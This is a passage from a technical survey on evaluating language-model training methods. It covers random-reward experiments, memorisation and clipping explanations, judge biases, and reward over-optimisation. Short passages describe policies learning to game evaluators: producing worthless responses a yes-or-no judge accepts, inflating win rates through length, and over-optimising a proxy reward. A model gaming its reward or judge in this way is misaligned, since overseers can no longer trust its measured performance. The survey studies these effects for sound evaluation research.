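Wu and colleagues wrote a generator called RandomCalculation to test whether random rewards would help on questions no model had seen. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with 1 to 20 steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They generated 1,000 expressions of each length and split the 5-step and 10-step sets each into 700 for training and 300 for testing.

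Many answers are long decimals, so a reward for exact matches would almost never have been positive. They used a graded reward instead, where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the true value and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

One of their examples has the value 8586.000365. An answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, an answer of 8500 earns 0.495, and an answer of 0 earns nothing. A model can therefore earn about half the reward by estimating well.

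Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with this reward and passed the best score the untrained model reached in 16 attempts at each problem. With random rewards, training was unstable and gave at most small gains on the 5-step problems, which faded on the 10-step ones. When the team inverted the reward, performance collapsed. Llama's results were similar, except that it did not pass its own best-of-16 score even with correct rewards.

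Wu and colleagues conclude that memorised answers explain the gains on MATH-500. The experiment supports this but does not rule out other explanations, because RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. It requires precise calculation with awkward numbers, where writing unexecuted code may help less, and its reward is graded. Random rewards may have failed on RandomCalculation because the model had no useful habit for them to strengthen.

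### Memorised answers as the explanation

Yan and colleagues looked for traces of memorisation inside models. They trained the models on wrong answers and measured perplexity, which falls as a model gives a text higher probability. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell in Qwen, although the perplexity of question and answer together rose. Both rose in Llama and OLMo. The researchers could also raise or lower Qwen's performance on contaminated questions by strengthening or weakening certain units in its middle layers.

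This is hard to explain if the training only taught a better answer format. However, in the tests of the model's internals, every question that went from wrong to right was counted as leaked, including any that the model had learned to solve.

If memorisation explains the gains, a higher score on an old benchmark does not show better reasoning, and a ranking of methods may reflect how readily each one gets the model to recall memorised answers. Comparing the methods on new questions would remove this problem.

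### The clipping rule

In the revised version of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to GRPO's clipping rule, an explanation the first version offered only as a hypothesis. The rule applies when the policy updates more than once on the same responses. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further increases, and once it has fallen by more than 20%, clipping blocks further decreases. With random rewards, increases and decreases cancel on average unless clipping blocks one of them.

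For a token that starts with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. Once the probability passes either limit, only updates that move it back take effect. But for a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit applies, and it blocks only decreases, so clipping pushes the token's probability up on balance. Wu and colleagues, who work through these two cases, point out that memorised answers consist largely of such high-probability tokens. Clipping and contamination could therefore together explain the gains from meaningless rewards.

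Experiments conflict on whether random rewards need clipping to produce gains. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though results varied widely between runs and some did well by chance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the comparison on the same model and found that runs often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

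They also calculate that, at their settings, the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changes. This calculation is less convincing than the runs because it ignores direction. The ordinary part averages out over many random rewards, so a much smaller effect that always goes in the same direction could still accumulate.

If clipping causes the gains from meaningless rewards, some differences between methods come from clipping rather than from what the methods learn from the reward. DPO doesn't use clipping, and variants of GRPO often change the clipping rule. New test questions would not remove this problem, because clipping could strengthen a useful behaviour that also helps on those questions.

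### The starting model

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit from random rewards because they make fewer mistakes that a random reward could reinforce. Suppose that $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, true rewards would give the correct responses a total weight of $n(G-n)/G$. Random rewards reduce this on average by

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

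For a group of 16, the loss is 4 when half the responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Its variance shrinks in the same proportion, which fits the reported observation that stronger models have smoother training curves. But the average loss equals the whole weight, so random rewards do not reinforce correct responses on average, however strong the model is, and the calculation does not explain why a strong model improves.

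In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training broke down. It also improved with clipping. This shows that gains from random rewards are not unique to Qwen, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when it trained on harder problems. The results do not rule out memorisation, because Chen and colleagues report contamination on MATH-500 in both the Llama base model and the stronger reasoning model. They also cite work by Oertell and others, who found no consistent benefit from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to evaluation artefacts.

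A high starting score does not guarantee a gain from random rewards. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following dropped by only two or three points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH when trained on 100 mathematics prompts, but barely changed when trained on 10,000 general chat prompts. Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards help only when the prompts are narrow and the model is already strongly disposed to answer them well. However, the mathematics set was also much smaller, so the model saw each prompt in it many more times.

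*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about the starting model. The team took two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of main pre-training and one from after a further 5 billion tokens of a mixture that included task-focused data. Each checkpoint wrote responses to arithmetic word problems from a generator. The team then trained each checkpoint on both sets of responses, and each response had the same random reward for both checkpoints. Each row of the table covers 16 runs and gives accuracy on new problems.

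| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more on average with either set of responses. Neither response quality nor memorised test questions can explain this difference, because both checkpoints trained on the same responses and the test problems were new. The mean is a fairer measure of the effect of random rewards than the best runs, which are striking but can only be identified with the answer key.

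Mao and colleagues also trained a mid-training checkpoint on prompts that kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem but replaced the question with random tokens. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, no run exceeded 23%. The instruction alone must have brought out a way of working the model already had. They acknowledge that this may be just a more reliable way of producing answers.

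On this account, the improvement on new questions is real but depends on the model's earlier training, so a researcher could not conclude that the reward taught the skill or that the method would help a model without that training. Gupta and Joshi regard the cause of the gains as an open question. The three explanations can all be partly right, so a comparison needs controls for each.

### Controls for a comparison

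A random-reward run trains each method again on the same prompts and settings, but replaces the checker with coin flips. Suppose method A gains 20 points with the checker and 15 with coin flips, while method B gains 18 and 5. The checker's information then accounts for about 5 points of A's gain and 13 of B's, even though A gained more in total. These figures are only estimates, because training on true rewards can work differently from training on random ones. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on true rewards used code more at first, then less as it got better at solving problems in words.

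For DPO and IPO, the equivalent control labels each preference pair by coin flip. With enough of these labels, the policy should end up where it started, as with coin-flip labels for tied pairs. GRPO can improve a model even when the rewards are meaningless, as the 21-point gain shows. On a model susceptible to this effect, GRPO could therefore beat DPO partly for reasons unrelated to the reward.

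A random-reward control needs more than one run. When Mao and colleagues let the later OLMo checkpoint generate its own responses during training, four of eight random-reward runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the mean gain was 26.8 points. If half of all runs improve this much, a single run has a 50% chance of missing the effect, and there is a 12.5% chance that three runs all miss it. The control also needs the same starting checkpoint as the main experiment. With the checkpoint from the end of main pre-training, only 5 billion tokens earlier, random rewards added 4.3 points on average and true rewards added 79.5. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points.

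**A format-only reward** is given to any response in which the extractor finds an answer, right or wrong. It measures how much a model gains from learning where to put its answer, the same effect that inflated scores outside mathematics in Lyu's study. It cannot replace the random-reward run, since on Qwen2.5-Math-7B the format-only reward gave a gain of 13.8 points and the random reward 21.4. The untrained model should also be tested with several prompts, because Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain only brought it up to the score it already had without the official chat template.

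The final test should include questions created after the model's release, along with any older benchmark the researchers want to report. If one method leads on the old questions but not on the new ones, memorisation is a likely reason. The partial-prompt test takes little enough compute to run on every older benchmark, and running it on newer questions shows how often the model completes a question by guessing.

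Repeating an experiment on a second Qwen model is a weak check because the two models may share training data and behaviour. OLMo is a useful second family because researchers can search its public training data for the test questions. If a method helps only one family, the result may still matter to people who use that family, but it does not support a general claim about the method.

These controls make a study more expensive, and most teams could not run all of them for twenty methods. They are most useful for the two or three methods that the conclusion depends on. Gupta and Joshi recommend random-reward runs and tests on more than one model family, as does the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*.

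### What new questions cannot rule out

A question can be new to a model that has practised on thousands like it. Mao and colleagues tested their model on generated problems throughout, and the gains grew after it had trained on task-focused data. Practice on similar problems is a plausible cause, although the experiment does not show which part of the new data mattered.

Changing only the numbers in a familiar problem has the same weakness. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in well-known benchmark questions, but stopped writing code when they gave the same problems a different story. A generator that fills a fixed template with random numbers would not have revealed the second result.

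A model may have already seen short problems in its training data. There are only about 10,000 ways to multiply two whole numbers from 0 to 100, and a large web corpus probably contains many of them. Ten-step expressions are much less likely to have appeared there. A public generator also becomes somewhat less useful over time, because developers can train new models on its output, even if that output never includes the exact test questions.

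Researchers can reduce the role of prior practice by inventing rules, such as a new arithmetic operation defined in the prompt, or by asking about invented facts, as Mao and colleagues did in another task. The model will still rely on general skills from pre-training, such as following instructions and tracking intermediate results. Researchers can measure how much these skills contribute by applying the same training method to several checkpoints of the same model, if its developer has published them.

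## Scoring with a language-model judge and correcting for its biases

No program can check whether advice is sound or a summary reads well, so researchers who compare preference methods on chat prompts usually rely on a language-model judge. If the judge's errors are tied to a feature of the response, such as its length, they can give the worse method the higher score, as a programmatic checker's errors can.

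### From responses to a win rate

Researchers choose a set of prompts and generate one response to each with the trained policy and another with a baseline model. They then use a template to show the judge each prompt with both responses, ask which response is better, and require a verdict in a format that a program can read. When they compute the policy's win rate, they usually count a tie as half a win.

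Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced an early benchmark of this kind in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their judge either compares two responses or scores a single response. Single scoring needs fewer judgements when there are many models, but it can miss small differences. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto always compare two responses. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard-Auto from questions users typed into a public chatbot site.

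| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80 hand-written questions with follow-ups | 805 instructions | 500, selected from 200,000 user queries |
| Baseline | None when scoring single responses | GPT-4 Turbo | An early GPT-4 |
| Verdict | A score or a choice | Probability that the policy's response is better | Five-point scale |
| Order of responses | Both orders | Random | Both orders |

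Arena-Hard-Auto's judge writes its own solution before comparing the responses. A Bradley-Terry model then turns the 1,000 verdicts on each policy into a win rate, with a confidence interval from resampling. Among 20 leading models, these intervals did not overlap for 87% of pairs, compared with 23% on MT-Bench. Two policies trained from the same starting model are usually much closer to each other than those models are. Most of the prompts are technical, because a language model selected them for qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge.

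The benchmarks have changed over time. AlpacaEval originally reported the plain win rate and added a correction for length in 2024, while Li, Chiang and colleagues designed Arena-Hard-Auto so that new user queries could replace old ones. A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark version, the judge and the baseline.

### Position

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of answers affects a judge's verdict. They had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs and favoured the answer shown first on 30%. An early Claude model favoured the answer shown first on 75%.

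*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) calls position bias negligible in newer models. When shown two identical responses, five judges chose the first at most 4 percentage points more often than the second. But the judges of 2023 also declared ties on identical answers, so this test cannot show that position bias has gone away.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They took pairs of responses that people had already ranked, added a feature that might mislead a judge, and counted how many of the judge's correct verdicts became wrong. For length and formatting, they used a language model to add the feature to the worse response and reduce it in the better one. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts that changed.

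| Judge | Worse response first | Worse response longer | Worse response better formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6 | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| o4-mini | 9.1 | 30.5 | 13.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 25.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.8 | 66.0 | 41.1 |

These rates include ordinary inconsistency as well as bias. Across all twelve biases studied, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell by more than 21. Zhou and colleagues also discarded rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the human ranking, which may have removed some of the most misleading pairs.

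If the order of the responses is random, position bias makes the two methods look more alike without favouring either. For example, if a judge ignores the content of 20% of pairs and picks the first response, a true win rate of 60% appears as 58%.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. In Soumik's tests, this raised agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench by between 0.7 and 4.7 points. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one response is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive, it lowered agreement by between 1.5 and 11.1 points. Part of that drop occurs because LLMBar has no ties, so any tie the judge declares counts as an error. In a win rate, counting a conflict as half a win for each side avoids this penalty.

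### Length

Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with repetition that added no information. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude model rated the padded version higher 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

Soumik ran a similar test on newer judges with 50 pairs, each containing a response and a version almost three times as long that added mostly filler. Other pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown. Each score in the table is the share of verdicts for the longer or markdown version minus the share for the other, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

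| Judge | Preference for the longer response | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, the standard error of a length score can be as large as 0.14, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude are consistent with no bias. The judges in both tables date from 2025 or earlier, and they differ enough from one another that anyone using a newer judge should repeat the tests.

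Judges are sometimes right to prefer longer responses. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the five judges correctly preferred the full version between 88% and 100% of the time. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) found that responses pasted three times over lost to the originals, while more detailed responses won. They conclude that length affects the verdict mainly through the amount of information in a response. This makes evaluation difficult, because additional information is not always useful to the reader.

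### The length-controlled win rate

Prompting a model for more detail could raise its plain AlpacaEval win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-4 Turbo's responses to concise, normal and detailed prompts with its normal responses. The win rate was 22.9% for concise responses and 64.3% for detailed ones.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' responses had been equally long. For a policy $m$, a baseline $b$ and a prompt $x$, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

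$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh d(x)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

Here $d(x)$ is the difference in length between the two responses, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict, and the tanh function limits the effect of extreme differences. The number $\gamma_x$ describes how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and the $\psi$ terms allow each model to be more or less sensitive to that. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate:

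$$100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

If the policy and the baseline are equally good, the model and prompt terms are zero. With a length coefficient of 1, a policy whose responses are half a standard deviation longer wins $\sigma(\tanh 0.5) = \sigma(0.462)$, or about 61%, of comparisons. Removing the length term lowers its win rate to $\sigma(0) = 50\%$, so the correction removes the 11-point advantage.

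That is right if the extra words are padding. But suppose the policy's responses are longer because they include steps that the baseline left out, and readers would also prefer them 61% of the time. The verdicts and lengths are the same, so the regression again gives 50%, which removes a real improvement. In the experiment by Meng and colleagues, SimPO's 5.5-point lead over DPO appeared only after this correction, so its validity depends on whether the extra length of DPO's responses was useful to readers.

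The correction also needs responses of varied length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check whether a model has produced both long and short responses. If nearly all of a policy's responses are 2 to 4 standard deviations longer than the baseline's, $\tanh d(x)$ almost always lies between 0.96 and 1. The length term is then almost constant, and the regression cannot separate it from the model term.

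In the test with concise and detailed responses, the correction narrowed the range of win rates to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of responses, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for that increase is moderate (p = 0.07). Human voters may also favour long responses, and a high correlation across models of very different ability is weak evidence that the correction ranks two similar policies properly.

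Manipulating response lengths can still raise the corrected score. In one test, it raised a win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. After Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large length coefficients, it raised the win rate to 12.2%.

### Formatting

In Soumik's tests, most model judges had a stronger bias towards markdown than towards length. Two people who judged 30 of the same pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time, whereas every model except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The gap is wide, although two people and 30 pairs are too few to establish how much readers value markdown.

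One remedy is to convert all responses to plain text before judging. This also removes tables and code blocks that may have helped the reader, so it suits a comparison of content better than one of overall usefulness. Dubois and colleagues note that their regression could include other features, such as the presence of lists, though it could then discount useful lists as it can useful length. Requiring the judge to reason step by step before its verdict lowered the markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro, but much of the bias remained.

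### The judge's own outputs

Zheng and colleagues observed that GPT-4 gave its own responses a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and that an early Claude model gave its own responses a win rate 25% higher. They had too little data to conclude that the models were biased towards their own responses.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every response out of ten, and two responses counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own responses against equally good ones from other models. The self-preference score is

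$$\beta_i = \rho_i - \rho_i^{\text{null}}$$

where $\rho_i$ is how often model $i$ chose its own response in both orders, and $\rho_i^{\text{null}}$ is how often it chose a designated response in both orders when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response 74% of the time against a comparison rate of 43%, a score of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19% of the time against 42%, a score of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own responses, nine significantly favoured those of others, and three showed no clear preference.

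Subtracting $\rho_i^{\text{null}}$ does not remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their definition includes each pair of outside responses twice, with each response as the designated one in turn, so $\rho_i^{\text{null}}$ is always half the share of pairs on which the verdict stayed the same in both orders. A judge that favours long responses and writes long ones will therefore get a positive score even if it has no special preference for its own work.

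A judge's preference for its own outputs distorts a comparison of training methods mainly when one method makes a policy resemble the judge more than another method does. AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, but this could lower every policy's win rate without changing their order.

### Models trained on a related model's data

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on a related model's data. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each wrote responses to 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set. The three large models then judged these "student" models against each other.

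The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. For example, if each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate over the other's student, each student averages 50% and the score is 20%.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral student and 27.9% with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero. When the judges were different models from the same series as the teachers, the score for the Mistral students was still 8.9%. The score shows that two judges disagree in a consistent direction, but not which of them is closer to what people prefer.

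The training method made a large difference to the score. In a separate test with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, Li, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the Mistral model on human-written data, then trained it by DPO on pairs of responses that the teachers had labelled but not written. The score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for fine-tuning on the teachers' own text. A plausible reason is that a label transfers much less of the teacher's style than a full response does. If a study compares supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's responses with DPO on GPT-4o's labels and uses GPT-4o as the judge, the fine-tuned model may have an unfair advantage.

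### How training amplifies a bias

In many studies, the same model family provides both the training labels and the test verdicts. For example, GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's original labels, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the responses in AlpacaEval 2. Training can then turn even a mild bias in the labels into a strong bias in the policy.

Suppose the labelling model chooses markdown over plain text in 60% of pairs with equally good content, and the reference policy uses markdown half the time. With unlimited labels and exact optimisation, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ raises the log-odds of markdown by $\log(0.6/0.4)/0.1 \approx 4.05$ nats, so the trained policy uses markdown in 98% of its responses. IPO with $\tau = 0.1$ raises them by 1 nat, which gives 73%. If the test judge picks markdown in 80% of otherwise equal pairs, DPO will beat IPO in about 58% of comparisons, although neither policy writes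 better content. Real training rarely goes this far, but a method that moves further from the reference policy can amplify a bias in the labels more.

Trained models provide some evidence of this. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2 models before and after DPO at three sizes, on AlpacaEval and on a version that matches each response with a baseline response of similar length. DPO helped on both, but its gains were larger without length matching. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, a Mistral model trained with DPO wrote responses about 28% longer than the baseline's, and the length correction lowered its win rate from 34.9% to 30.0%. That system also picked the best of 16 samples for each prompt, which may account for some of the extra length.

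When the judge supplies the reward during training, a policy can also learn to trigger the judge's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten training runs with a yes-or-no judge collapsed after the policies learned to produce worthless responses that the judge accepted.

### Panels of judges

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human answers as the standard. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the panel is worth roughly

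$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions. When they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Majority voting was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the panel was worth 1.99 votes and scored 92.7%, below the best judge's 95.5%. Researchers could not have known beforehand which judge would be best, so a panel still offers some protection against choosing a poor one.

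Using models from different companies did little to reduce the judges' shared errors. On the sentence questions, judges from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than judges from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors to 0.456. Weighted voting and other established ways to combine the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. The tests all had short, fixed answers, so the correlation on open-ended responses could be higher or lower.

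A panel can still reduce a bias that differs between judges. In Soumik's tests, some judges favoured longer responses and others did not, so averaging the five judges' scores would give a weaker length bias than using Llama or Gemini Pro alone. Averaging would not remove the bias towards markdown, because all five judges had it.

### Choosing and checking a correction

A correction that helps one judge may not help another. Soumik gave judges a scoring guide, asked them to reason step by step and showed them the answers in both orders. On MT-Bench, this combination raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5%, but GPT-4o gained less than a point and Gemini Pro lost half a point. On LLMBar, it lowered Llama's agreement from 66.5% to 53.5%. Step-by-step reasoning alone did better than the combination on LLMBar and raised Claude's agreement from 74% to 87%.

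Giving the judge a reference answer helps on questions that have one. In 20 trials on mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times with the ordinary prompt and 3 times with a reference solution. To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better response separately on five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and take the majority verdict. This removed only 31.5% of the bias on average.

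The evidence is mixed on whether rewriting responses reduces a judge's bias towards related models. Rewriting responses to remove their style lowered the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. But in a test against human verdicts, paraphrasing did not reduce GPT-4's bias towards models trained on its outputs. An adjustment fitted to a separate set of examples reduced that bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points. The safest precaution is to use a judge from a family that supplied neither the training responses nor the labels, although Kohli's results suggest that it will still share some errors with the models that did.

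A team should report win rates with and without whatever corrections it uses, along with each method's average response length and share of responses in markdown. It also needs people to judge a sample of direct comparisons between the two methods. Suppose the judge picks method A on 25% of the pairs where people preferred B, and picks B on 15% of the pairs where people preferred A. If people preferred each method equally often, the judge would still give A a win rate of 55%. With 300 human-labelled pairs, the estimate of that five-point advantage has a standard error of about 2.3 points. That is precise enough to cast doubt on a small lead for A, but not to correct it accurately.

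## Choosing between checkers, fixed reward models and judges

A model's scores from a judge can rise greatly while its scores on questions with known answers barely improve. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) scored the same models on Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses a judge, and on SOS-Bench, which they built by combining 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety. SOS-Bench has about 152,000 test items, all with known answers.

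The table covers three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. Each cell gives the score before and after DPO on UltraFeedback.

| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
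| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

DPO more than doubled the Magpie model's judge score, lowered its world knowledge score by 1.8 points and raised its safety score by 5.0. The last two changes are much larger than the sampling error, which is at most about half a point. The changes in instruction following are too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that DPO had made all three models much better, but the other columns show small gains and losses.

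These results come from one preference dataset and mostly from one method, so they don't establish how preference optimisation performs in general. ORPO did better than DPO in the same test, but no method improved on its starting model without getting worse on at least one of the three checkable measures.

### What the judge rewarded

To find out what influenced the judge's scores, Feuer and colleagues altered the responses of the Magpie model trained with DPO and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Making one important fact wrong in every response lowered the model's score by 13% relative to the original. Making the responses bland and repetitive lowered it by 8%, compressing them as much as possible by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic, irritating tone by 96%.

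This comparison somewhat understates how much weight the judge gives to factual accuracy. One false statement in a long answer is a smaller change than an obnoxious tone throughout, and many users would also reject the obnoxious answer. But a judge that deducts only 13% when every response contains a significant error is unlikely to detect a loss of knowledge as small as the one in the table.

In another test, four judges rated each model on five qualities as well as overall. Across models, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. Each judge gave all its ratings together, so a good general impression could have raised the style rating, and the correlation does not prove that style determined the overall score.

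### The case for judges

The best argument for judges is that their scores predict how people vote. Across eight leading models, the judge's scores on Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with human votes on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.68 for HELM and 0.65 for LiveBench, two collections of questions with known answers. If these figures are right, the judge's scores reflect something users respond to that the checkable benchmarks don't measure.

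Eight models are too few to establish this difference. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.81 is about 0.25 to 0.96, which includes the other two values. The correlation of 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues found for AlpacaEval is firmer evidence because it covers 38 models.

One can also dispute the definition of alignment behind SOS-Bench. Feuer and colleagues call one model better aligned than another if it does better on all three measures. They use world knowledge as a measure of honesty, because a model cannot reliably give true answers it has not learned. But a model with more world knowledge can still give misleading answers, and one with less can indicate when it lacks an answer. The definition also fails to rank the Magpie model before and after DPO, since one version scores higher on world knowledge and the other on safety. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that assuming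 a single better aligned model exists is controversial.

Someone who wants help with a difficult letter could reasonably prefer the version trained with DPO, even though it scores slightly lower on factual questions. The benchmark results conflict partly because the benchmarks measure different things, and a paper that uses only one kind should limit its claims to what that kind measures.

### A fixed reward model as the gold standard

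A fixed reward model is an intermediate option between a checker and a judge. A researcher takes an existing reward model trained on human preferences, freezes it, and uses it in place of people throughout an experiment. It can score any chat response, as a judge can, but like a checker it always gives the same response the same score and can label hundreds of thousands of pairs at little cost.

Gao and colleagues used this approach to study over-optimisation, where the gold reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their proxies had 3 million to 3 billion. They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In each case a simple formula described the gold reward. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance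 from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward was

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two formulas and depend on the proxy's size and training data. This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty in DPO. A large $\alpha$ means that optimisation initially pays off well, and a large $\beta$ means that the proxy's errors soon undo the gains. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the distances at which the gold reward peaks:

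$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{PPO}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain from best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and falls to zero at $d = 5$. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so $d = 2.5$ corresponds to about 1,400 samples per prompt.

The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula cannot hold close to the initial policy because its slope would be infinite there.

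Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow normal distributions. If selection raises the proxy score by some amount, the gold reward rises on average by the fraction

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

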